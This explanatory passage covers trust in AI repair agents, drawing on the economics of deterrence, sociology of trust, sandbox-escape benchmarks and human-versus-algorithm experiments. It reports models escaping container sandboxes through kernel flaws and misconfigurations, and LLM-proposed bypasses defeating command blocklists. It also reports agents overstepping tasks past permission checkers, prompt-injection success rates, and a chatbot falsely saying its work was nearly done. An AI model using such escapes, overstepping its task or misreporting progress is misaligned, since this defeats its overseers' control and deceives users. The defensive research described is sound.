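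Self-interest can keep a stranger honest. Suppose a criminal offers the engineer a sum G for the customer database. The shop has a probability d of catching the engineer, who would then suffer a penalty S that includes the lost job, the ruined reputation and any punishment by a court. Since the engineer receives G whether or not they are caught, their expected gain from selling the data is G − dS. Self-interest therefore favours honesty if dS is greater than G.

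| Engineer's situation | Gain G | Chance of being caught d | Penalty S | Expected penalty dS | Does self-interest favour honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the job, with reliable logs | $20,000 | 25% | $400,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Settled in the job, but able to erase the logs | $20,000 | 2% | $400,000 | $8,000 | No |
| About to leave the country for good | $20,000 | 25% | $40,000 | $10,000 | No |

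With a penalty of $400,000, the engineer stays honest as long as the chance of being caught is above 5%. The owner doesn't have to like the engineer or even know them, which is an advantage for any business that hires strangers.

The calculation can't be the whole explanation, because many engineers who could erase the logs still never sell the data. The sociologist Susan Shapiro asked in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987) why people so rarely take the many chances they have to abuse trust, and left the question open. Character must be part of the answer, since someone who would never consider selling the data isn't comparing dS with G.

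Scholars also disagree about whether relying on penalties counts as trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a coworker they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any harm. They call this cooperation without trust, since the employee faces little risk. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected on similar grounds to theories like Hardin's, saying that they reduce trust to knowledge and power. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, replies in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that this objection oversimplifies. Baier would probably side with Becker, because an employer who counts only on an engineer's fear of prison isn't counting on goodwill. The shop owner doesn't need to settle the question, because the penalty still gives the engineer a reason to behave that the owner can understand and check.

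S is much harder to identify for a software agent, which has no salary, savings, career or liberty to lose. The owner could revoke its access or shut it down, but that would deter the agent only if it expected the loss, gave it weight in its decisions, and would bear it itself. A copy of a model that runs for one night and then stops is unlikely to meet these conditions. Developers penalise bad behaviour during training, which changes how the model acts later, but this is closer to forming a character than to holding an agent accountable for a particular night's work.

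If S is zero, dS is zero for any d, so better monitoring adds no deterrence, though it can still help the owner stop the agent or repair the damage. Giving the agent something to lose would create a new problem, because an agent that acted to avoid being shut down would have a reason to hide its mistakes, as engineers who fear for their jobs do. The gain G is just as hard to identify, since an agent has no use for $20,000. The harms described so far came from mistakes, planted instructions and shortcuts to a legitimate goal, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent any of these.

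The question therefore applies to the company behind the agent, which can lose money and customers, and whose managers a court can punish. For the company, G is what it saves by being careless. Suppose it could save $2 million by skipping a round of safety tests, with a 10% chance that someone later traces a failure to the skipped tests. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for skipping them to lose the company money on average.

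A single shop can't impose a penalty of that size. If its contract limits compensation to a year's fees of $2,400, its claim adds only $240 to the expected penalty. Ten thousand shops with the same fault would add $2.4 million, which is enough. A fault that hit only a hundred shops would add $24,000, and the company would do better to skip the tests. So each owner relies mainly on the other owners' claims for protection, and has almost none against a rare fault. Fines, lawsuits and lost business can raise the penalty well above what the contracts provide, but bankruptcy limits it, because a company can't pay more than it has.

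### The people who vouch for a system

Thompson's advice to trust the people who wrote the software is one version of the claim that trust in a system is really trust in people. Giddens uses the term "abstract systems" for money and for bodies of expertise, such as medicine and aviation, that most people use without understanding. The public meets these systems at what he calls access points, where someone represents them in person, such as a grave judge, a solemn doctor or a cheerful cabin crew. Giddens thought that the crew's studied calm probably reassures passengers as much as any number of safety statistics.

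This reassurance is partly a performance. Experts keep much of their work out of sight. One reason, according to Giddens, is that patients would trust hospital staff less if they knew about all the mistakes on the wards. A bad experience at an access point can also put someone off the whole system, as when a householder gives up on heating engineers and learns to fix the boiler. An agent's performance is even less informative, because the program that made the repair also writes the calm message the owner reads in the morning.

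Giddens wrote that everyone knows the real object of trust is the system, rather than the people who represent it. Faith in the people is faith that they will operate the system properly, while faith in the system rests on technical principles that the public takes to be correct. An airline passenger, for example, needs to trust both the crew and the principles by which the plane flies.

Shapiro comes closer to saying that trust in a system is trust in people. She started from the argument of another sociologist, Mark Granovetter, that trust in business comes mainly from personal relationships, and asked what happens when people don't have those relationships. They can avoid depending on strangers, spread their risks, deal only with acquaintances or write detailed contracts. None of these helps much in a modern economy, where a person depends on strangers dozens of times a day, including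 the people who run the water treatment plant. Contracts also require customers to know what to ask for, and people often hire an expert because they don't know this themselves.

Institutions that Shapiro calls the guardians of trust fill the gap. Professional bodies decide who may practise, inspectors and auditors look for misconduct, and courts and licensing boards punish it. Employers separate duties so that a fraud needs several conspirators, and rotate staff to break up existing conspiracies. Insurers pay when all this fails. Some of these measures carry over easily to software agents, since an owner can divide a job between agents or insure against the damage. Others depend on having a person to punish, such as a doctor who could lose a licence.

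The guardians, such as auditors and insurers, are themselves strangers whom the public has to trust. An accounting firm may earn half its revenue from one client, which it could lose by giving an honest bad report. Some swindlers have promised investors that an insurance company would cover any losses, when the insurer was a shell company that the swindlers ran themselves. Supervising the guardians requires more guardians, who must also be trusted. "So who guards the guardians? Trust does", Shapiro concluded. The public would have to trust an AI company's auditors in the same way.

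Tighter control also prevents useful work. Shapiro quotes the sociologist Donald Cressey, who told a conference of accountants that strict controls on all staff would greatly reduce embezzlement, but that "very little business would be done". People hire an expert to use judgement they lack, and each rule that prevents an abuse of that judgement also prevents some good use of it. The sandbox around a repair agent likewise blocks some useful actions along with harmful ones.

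### Banks, aircraft and lifts

Much of modern life depends on people trusting systems as well as other people. People ride in lifts without knowing who designed, installed or inspected them, board aircraft built by strangers, and leave their savings with banks whose managers they couldn't name. An AI company could fairly argue that agents are the next system of this kind, and that unease about them will fade as people become familiar with them.

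Luhmann would reply that most of this isn't trust. He wrote that taking part in a large system such as the economy "requires confidence, but not trust", because nobody can really opt out. Giddens agrees that modern life largely forces such attitudes on people. Someone may refuse to drink fluoridated tap water, but hardly anyone gives up piped water altogether. On this view, people's use of a system is weak evidence of what they would do if they had a choice. The shop still has a choice, because it can wait for its engineer.

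Shapiro replies that many guardians oversee lifts and aircraft. Passengers have never met the lift inspector, but their society employs inspectors and can punish negligent ones. Passengers have an even better reason to trust pilots, who will be on board if the aircraft crashes. Pilots' interests therefore encapsulate those of their passengers to a degree that is rare between strangers.

Neither reply fully answers the objection. People also use lifts because lifts have worked almost every time before. Giddens concedes that such experience supports much of the public's faith in expert systems, although he doesn't think it explains all of it. Someone who had never heard of lift inspectors could still reasonably use one. So the saying that people trust only people is false for simple machines with long records, because people rely on the machine itself.

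A historical case that Shapiro cites also counts against the idea that people really trust those who vouch for a system. In 1823 a Massachusetts company offered the public both life insurance and the management of money in trust. It collected $696 from life insurance and almost $70,000 from the trust business. The same company stood behind both, so its reputation can't explain the hundredfold difference. The public regarded life insurance as hazardous. A shop owner today might similarly let a company's model draft emails but not deploy code.

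An agent has neither a lift's long record nor its narrow range of behaviour. A lift only goes up and down, and it changes little from year to year. The repair agent handles a different fault each night, and the company behind it may replace the underlying model several times a year, so a different model may have produced its past successes. People could still come to rely on agents as they rely on lifts. This would happen soonest with narrow, repetitive jobs, where a record builds up quickly and each new model can be tested on old cases.

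### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Some philosophers think that an AI system could not be a proper object of trust, however long its track record. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting something means predicting that it will do what one needs. AI can meet that condition, but Ryan considers this only reliance. On the affective account, the trusted party must be moved by goodwill, and AI has no emotions. On the normative account, the trusted party must be responsible for what it does, and nobody can hold AI responsible. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI but not trust it. He objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI", which a European Commission expert group had adopted, because it draws attention away from the people and organisations who should answer for the technology.

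The computer scientists Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They define trust in AI as a user's belief that a particular contract will hold, where the user is vulnerable if it doesn't. The contract may be that a system reaches a certain accuracy or keeps data private, and a user can trust it to do one but not the other. Trust is warranted only if it results from the system's ability to keep the contract. An owner who trusts a repair agent because of its reassuring tone therefore has unwarranted trust, even if the agent is excellent.

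The definition by Jacovi and colleagues is more useful to an engineer, who can test whether a stated contract holds. It works less well when nobody can state the contract in full. An agent told to "repair the checkout and damage nothing else" still has to decide whether cancelling a stuck order counts as damage. Shapiro found the same weakness in contracts between people, and Baier's babysitter broke no written rule by painting the nursery purple.

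One weakness in Ryan's argument is that people speak of trusting a bank, and feel betrayed when it cheats them, even though a bank has no emotions. Ryan could answer that a bank consists of people and that the law can hold it responsible. But the argument would then depend mostly on responsibility and little on emotion. Even if Ryan is right that people shouldn't trust AI, they may still trust it in the psychological sense. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies to any party that the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own, and an agent that chooses its own steps while working overnight can easily give that impression.

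Much of the disagreement is over words. Ryan could describe what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust as reliance backed by good evidence, and both would want the owner to test the agent before handing over the credentials. They differ over whether someone must answer for a failure. Ryan holds that some person or organisation always must, while a definition based on contracts lets the owner establish that the agent broke its contract without identifying anyone responsible.

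### Agreeing on what counts as proof

In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced the history of attempts to prove computer systems correct. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on anyone's character, but he found that people had to agree on what counted as a proof before one could reassure them.

His most telling case is VIPER, a microprocessor that scientists at the British Ministry of Defence designed in the 1980s for uses where a failure could kill. Its promoters advertised its design as mathematically proven. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to sell the technology, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging among other things that this claim was false. Critics said that the chain of formal reasoning from the specification to the circuit was incomplete. Defenders replied that engineers and mathematicians had always accepted less formal arguments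 as proofs, and that most of mathematics would count as unproved by the critics' standard. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

MacKenzie traced the quarrel to a difference between professions. Most mathematicians considered a proof to be an argument that convinced other experts, while many specialists in computer verification considered it a sequence of steps explicit enough for a machine to check. In 1991 the ministry's standard for safety-critical software distinguished a formal proof from a "rigorous argument". The committee's decision settled the matter for the ministry's suppliers at least, although logic alone had not determined which definition was right.

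A proof is still not a matter of opinion, because once people have agreed on the rules, a machine can check whether the proof follows them, regardless of the designer's reputation or the buyer's mood. The seL4 team's proof can be checked this way, and its published list of assumptions leaves much less room for a quarrel like the one over VIPER. But somebody still has to decide whether those assumptions are acceptable for a particular use. A shop owner with no training in logic will have to choose an expert to make that decision.

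## Tests of whether sandboxes hold

Security theory covers what a sandbox depends on, but only an experiment can show whether today's agents can break out of one. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first systematic test, SandboxEscapeBench. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

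### A sandbox inside a sandbox

A test of whether an agent can escape its sandbox has to be safe even when the agent succeeds. Marchand and colleagues therefore ran each agent in a container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws. They put a secret line of text in a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent passes by submitting that text, which it should be able to get only by leaving the container. If the agent escapes the container, the virtual machine still separates it from the computer that runs the test.

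The agent can run commands inside the container, usually with full administrator rights there. Its instructions tell it to escape but don't identify the flaw. Nobody monitors it or tries to stop it.

Four of the 18 scenarios concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts and runs each container, and six concern the kernel. Some of the flaws are configuration mistakes, such as giving the container more privileges than it needs. Others are bugs that newer versions have fixed. An expert rated each scenario from level 1, which should take a security professional less than ten minutes, to level 5, which should take one to two hours.

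During development, models found four ways out of the sandbox that the designers hadn't planned. Two exploited weak login settings on the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the one being tested. The designers were specialists focused on escapes, so an ordinary business would probably leave more gaps.

### Which models escaped

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts per scenario. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Soon afterwards they tested four newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for nine of the thirteen models.

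| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 2.5 million | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
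| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

At the two easiest levels, the best of the original models escaped every time. In *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI warns that configuration mistakes like the ones at those levels easily arise in developers' tools and quickly built agents. The 14% for Opus 4.5 at level 5 comes entirely from one scenario, in which Marchand and colleagues had seen it use an easier flaw than the intended one. In its own summary, AISI credits none of the original models with solving the hardest scenarios.

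Larger models scored much higher than smaller ones from the same company, but the score depends on willingness as well as skill. GPT-5.2 scored far lower than the older GPT-5. It gave up before running out of tokens in 92% of its failures, while Opus 4.5 never gave up. GPT-5.2 also objected to the task at some point in nearly half of all its attempts. An owner can't rely on this reluctance as part of the sandbox, because it may disappear with the next model or a different prompt.

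The success rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so retrying is cheap. In its worst scenario, Mythos Preview succeeded once in five attempts. If its true chance there is 20%, it has a 67% chance of getting out at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

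Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once. Part of its lead over Opus 4.5 may come from having 40 times the budget, but the public scenarios are still too easy now to measure the strongest models. In all 14 of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more. The shop might still consider a crash harmful if the sandbox shared a machine with the live checkout.

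Five attempts per scenario is a small sample. Marchand and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals in which five escapes out of five are consistent with a true escape rate as low as 57%, and no escapes out of five with a rate as high as 43%. An owner who tested a sandbox five times and saw no escape would have learned very little. The difficulty levels are also a poor guide to what is hard for models, since Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4, so it would be unwise to leave a flaw unfixed just because a human expert would need an hour to exploit it.

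AISI reported that every escape by the original models used a previously disclosed weakness. This offers limited reassurance, because every scenario contained such a weakness and the models had no need to find a new one. The benchmark also excluded attacks on hypervisors. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that, in the test Schneier discussed, a specialised OpenAI model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times, the last time using previously unknown flaws. It also reports that the model failed to escape from Firecracker, a stripped-down design built for security. Careful configuration and prompt security updates would protect the shop from the flaws in SandboxEscapeBench, but not from flaws that an agent is the first to find.

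### How often real sandboxes have flaws

An agent escapes only if its sandbox has a usable flaw, the agent tries to get out, and the attempt works:

P(escape) = P(flaw) × P(tries, given a flaw) × P(succeeds, given both)

Marchand and colleagues put a flaw in every scenario and told every agent to escape, so their results estimate only how often an agent succeeds when a flaw exists and it tries to escape. Suppose one shop in fifty has a usable flaw in its sandbox, and an agent tries to escape on one night in a hundred. With Mythos Preview's 84% success rate, the chance of an escape from a randomly chosen shop on a given night is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.84, or about 1 in 6,000. The first two numbers are invented, and there is little real evidence on either.

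*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined the public record of flaws in the engines, the software that does the isolating, behind five sandbox products. In the two years to May 2026, the five engines had 11 published flaws, seven of which might allow an escape. Four of the seven were in the ordinary container engine, two were in Firecracker and one was in Cloud Hypervisor. The last two are virtual-machine engines, and Cloud Hypervisor had two published flaws in all. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape to the host. Over the same period, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws. Most of those probably don't allow an escape, but every ordinary container depends on that kernel.

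The fifth engine, libkrun, had no published flaws, but that may be because nobody had looked hard enough to find any. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking because its makers don't test it continuously with automatically generated inputs and no academic had studied it.

Makers of the engines usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public. The products built on those engines were slower to adopt the fixes, and some still used engine versions more than a year old. One product also prevented its users from adding five of seven standard protections, largely because its own code ran containers with excessive privileges. A model like GPT-5 doesn't need to discover anything new to exploit mistakes like these.

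Homemade lists of forbidden commands, which some developers use instead of a proper sandbox, seem to be less secure. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran them in a sandbox to see which worked. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this design 50 years earlier because a list of forbidden commands allows any command its writer forgot to include.

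Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary container as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a tightly restricted container inside it.

### Defences that depend on the model's behaviour

Better sandboxes may not keep up with better models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, called it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing such environments in an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She argues that agents will be much more capable six months after any improvement to the sandbox, and that if their motives are the same, they will search hard for the remaining holes. She wants developers to produce models that aren't inclined to cheat, which would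 make escape attempts less likely.

Agents with ordinary jobs seem to cross boundaries only occasionally. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave three coding agents tasks that tempted them to make forbidden requests. In 90 runs, a simple filter with no AI model stood between the agent and the service. Agents made 11 forbidden requests across 5 of these runs, and the filter blocked them all. In another 45 runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7, although the service itself refused three of them. These are small numbers from an artificial setting.

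Dhuri also tried to test whether a page of written rules would restrain the agents. Because of an error in the test program, agents with the rules always ran behind the filter, so the experiment couldn't answer the question. It did show that rules can have side effects. OpenAI's Codex followed a general rule that conflicted with its tasks, and its score on hidden tests of its work fell from 99% to 68%.

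Resistance to prompt injection also depends on the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7, the attackers' success rate rose from about 0.1% on one attempt to between 5% and 6% over 100 adaptive attempts, so persistence made them at least fifty times as likely to succeed. The rate over 100 attempts is still below the 9.5% expected if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance. The gap could come from rounding, since a true rate of 0.05% would give about 5%, or perhaps most targets resist every attempt and a few are weak.

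Newer models do better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company made 720 injection attempts against models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result is still consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The company had also tuned its attacks against an older model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the one in use.

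Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's checker stopped about 83% of the actions in which Claude overstepped its task. That figure rests on only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

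Vague requests make this problem much worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used 128 requests that left the target or the risk unclear, and 81% of the resulting actions that should have been stopped went ahead. Some were file edits that auto mode doesn't check. The checker let through 70% of the risky actions that reached it. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. But the tasks included restarting services and cancelling jobs, and an everyday request like "fix the checkout by morning" is also fairly ambiguous.

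A person may be an even weaker check. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them stopped it, while the checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

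### Miss rates and boundaries

A miss rate records how often a defence failed in a sample of cases. It predicts future failures only if new cases resemble the sample, and attackers search for cases that don't. A boundary, if it works, stops every attempt to cross it.

However, the boundary may not work, because its trusted computing base may contain an unknown flaw. For the owner, the sandbox then also has a miss rate, though one that behaves differently over time.

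Suppose there is a 2% chance that the shop's sandbox has a flaw the agent could use. If the flaw exists, an agent that tries to escape has a 20% chance of succeeding each night, so the chance of an escape on the first night is 0.4%. Suppose the alternative is a checker with a 0.4% chance each night of letting through a serious mistake, independently of other nights. After n nights, the chance of at least one failure is 0.02 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) for the sandbox and 1 − 0.996ⁿ for the checker.

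| Nights | Sandbox has failed at least once | Checker has failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 33% |

The two defences are equally likely to fail on the first night, but after 100 nights the checker is about 16 times as likely to have failed. The sandbox's cumulative risk levels off at 2% because repeated attempts can't create a usable flaw if the sandbox has none. A hundred nights without a failure are also better evidence for the sandbox, because they make it more likely that it has no flaw this agent can use, while the checker's chance of failing on the next night is still 0.4%.

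This advantage lasts only while the sandbox and the agent stay the same. A software update can introduce a flaw, and a more capable model may be able to exploit one that its predecessor couldn't. After either change, past nights without incident are weaker evidence that the sandbox will hold. An owner who replaces the model every few months never builds up a long record with any one model.

A flaw in a widely used sandbox would also expose every company that relies on it at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Companies that use the same checker share its weaknesses too, but many of the problems it misses depend on what a particular user asked for, so those failures would be less likely to happen all at once.

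Running the checker inside the sandbox, as Anthropic advises, reduces the risk most when the two fail for different reasons. The checker might stop an agent that has started looking for a way out of the sandbox, and the sandbox would still protect the rest of the business from a harmful command that the checker let through. Neither would help much against a plausible but faulty repair to the checkout, because the sandbox has to allow the deployment and the checker mainly tests whether the user authorised it.

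## Experiments on people choosing between a human and a machine

Sandbox tests measure what an agent can do, but an owner's decision to let it work unattended also depends on how people judge machines. Psychologists study this by letting people choose between a human and a machine, often with a little money at stake. People's choices depend heavily on the task and on how well the human and the machine have each done before, so they don't simply prefer other people.

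### After people see a machine make a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the best-known evidence that people avoid machines, reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants used application data to predict how well real business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether to base their bonus (up to $10 in the laboratory) on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger.

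Before choosing, participants saw results on earlier cases from the model, the human, both or neither. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This held even for people who had seen both sets of results, although 83% of them had seen the model outperform the human.

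The effect was stronger in the student experiments than in the airline experiments, based on a rough comparison of the published test results. The comparison uses the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no facts are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. Phi between watching both forecasters and rejecting the model was 0.38 and 0.23 in the student experiments and 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments, where the model's lead was much larger. People may forgive a machine more easily when it is far better than they are, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

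Part of the lost confidence in the model was a reasonable correction. In one airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed six. They also overrated humans, expecting 17 correct answers when people managed about two, but watching a human fail lowered confidence much less. In the first experiment, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it by about 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing the human's larger mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments.

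Participants also believed that humans learned from mistakes better than the model did. This could explain why an engineer who once broke the checkout gets another chance. It would be a fair reason to treat an agent differently if the agent repeated a mistake every night until somebody changed its instructions.

### A little control over the result

In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers let some participants change the model's forecasts within strict limits. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose to use the model.

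| Task | People in the experiment | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73% to 76% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% to 77% |
| Students' test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 68% to 71% |

The amount of control hardly affected how many people chose the model. In the third experiment, participants could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, and 71%, 71% and 68% chose the model, respectively. The model's forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a change of 2 could correct only a small part of the error. Most people did not use the full adjustment allowed. In a fourth experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and kept their confidence in the model after it made mistakes.

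The participants with limited control usually earned more, because they used the model instead of their own judgement, which was worse. More freedom could cancel this benefit. In the airline task, people who could completely overrule half of the model's forecasts did no better than people who could change none.

Permission prompts might reassure an owner in the same way. Approving each step gives the owner a feeling of control, which may lead them to accept the agent even if the prompts stop very few mistakes, and fewer still once approval fatigue sets in. The experiments therefore offer a way to make people accept agents, but making owners comfortable does not protect them.

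### When people prefer the machine

In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. Researchers score such experiments by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and her colleagues found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Someone who first guesses 60, hears 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

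People may treat the label "algorithm" mainly as a sign of how good the advice is. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice from a source that seemed poor and 48% of the way towards advice from one that seemed good, so they gave their own judgement more weight even when the adviser seemed good. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, describes this preference for one's own judgement as one of the most consistent findings in the field. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program may therefore not distrust programs in particular, and might have overruled a colleague too.

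Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people's preference for a human over an algorithm also depends on how objective the task seems. They asked people how much they would trust a qualified human or an algorithm with each of a long list of tasks, from ones that people consider objective, such as estimating air traffic, to subjective ones, such as recommending music. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reuses 26 of the tasks and reports that the original participants trusted the human more in 77% of those.

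The 2015 and 2019 findings conflict less than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not watched the model were also more confident in it than in the human, and only those who had seen its mistakes lost this extra confidence. Participants in the 2015 experiments also chose to bet on the model more often over a stranger's judgement than over their own.

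On this evidence, if the shop's owner had never seen the agent fail, they could easily choose it over an unknown contractor to fix a technical fault. The shop's own engineer might refuse to use the same agent, with the same record, after watching it break something, especially if the engineer could do the repair.

### What has held up since 2025

Two large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, confirm that the preference depends on the situation. Both measure it in Cohen's d, the difference between two average responses divided by the standard deviation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = 0.50).

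These differences are modest. If one person rated a human and another rated an AI, and ratings followed the usual bell curve, a preference of 0.50 for humans would mean that the human got the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. MIT Sloan gives predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting as examples of tasks on which people prefer AI. Repairing a checkout is similarly impersonal, so an owner's choice would probably depend on whether the agent seemed more capable than the engineer.

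*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covered two decades of experiments on consumers, with 440 effects and 76,142 participants. On average, participants preferred humans (d = 0.21), but this preference had almost disappeared in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies. The claim that people generally dislike machines has therefore not held up well, though the conditions that earlier researchers identified still seem to matter.

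Experiments with language models often find that people prefer the machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, then answer those five again. In the experiment comparing advisers, participants followed the language model 83% of the time and a human 65% of the time. A good record also helped the model more than it helped the human.

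The human adviser in that experiment was another participant. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, and an earlier group had answered only 47% of them correctly when choosing between two options, so participants had little reason to defer to one another. The same applies to *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), in which students judged how much of a fake news article a human had written. They relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers, but they also relied more on linguistic experts than on peers.

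Experts do much better against the machine. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures. They found it easier to read, better suited to the person's situation and less likely to cause financial harm, with differences of d = 0.27 to 0.47. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found a closer result in a forecasting task, where people gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to both a personal AI and a human expert. The uncertainty range for the expert's weight was 0.37 to 0.71, so the result doesn't establish a preference either way.

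The shop's engineer is an expert whom the owner also knows, and none of these studies tested that combination. If people prefer a model to an anonymous student, that is weak evidence about whether they would prefer it to a trusted colleague.

How people rate an adviser may also have little effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

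Errors do not always drive users away. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had made her more capable overall. A medical student who received a false figure when asking for investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

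The student was describing reliance rather than trust. But the study recruited daily users, so it missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake. It is therefore weak evidence against the 2015 experiments, in which a single choice could show that someone had given up on the machine.

### Who gets the blame

Losing confidence in what a machine will do next is different from blaming it for what has already happened. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues studied blame by describing imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and another could intervene, and each could be a human or a machine.

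When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and his colleagues worried that the public would react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries would therefore hold manufacturers to too low a standard.

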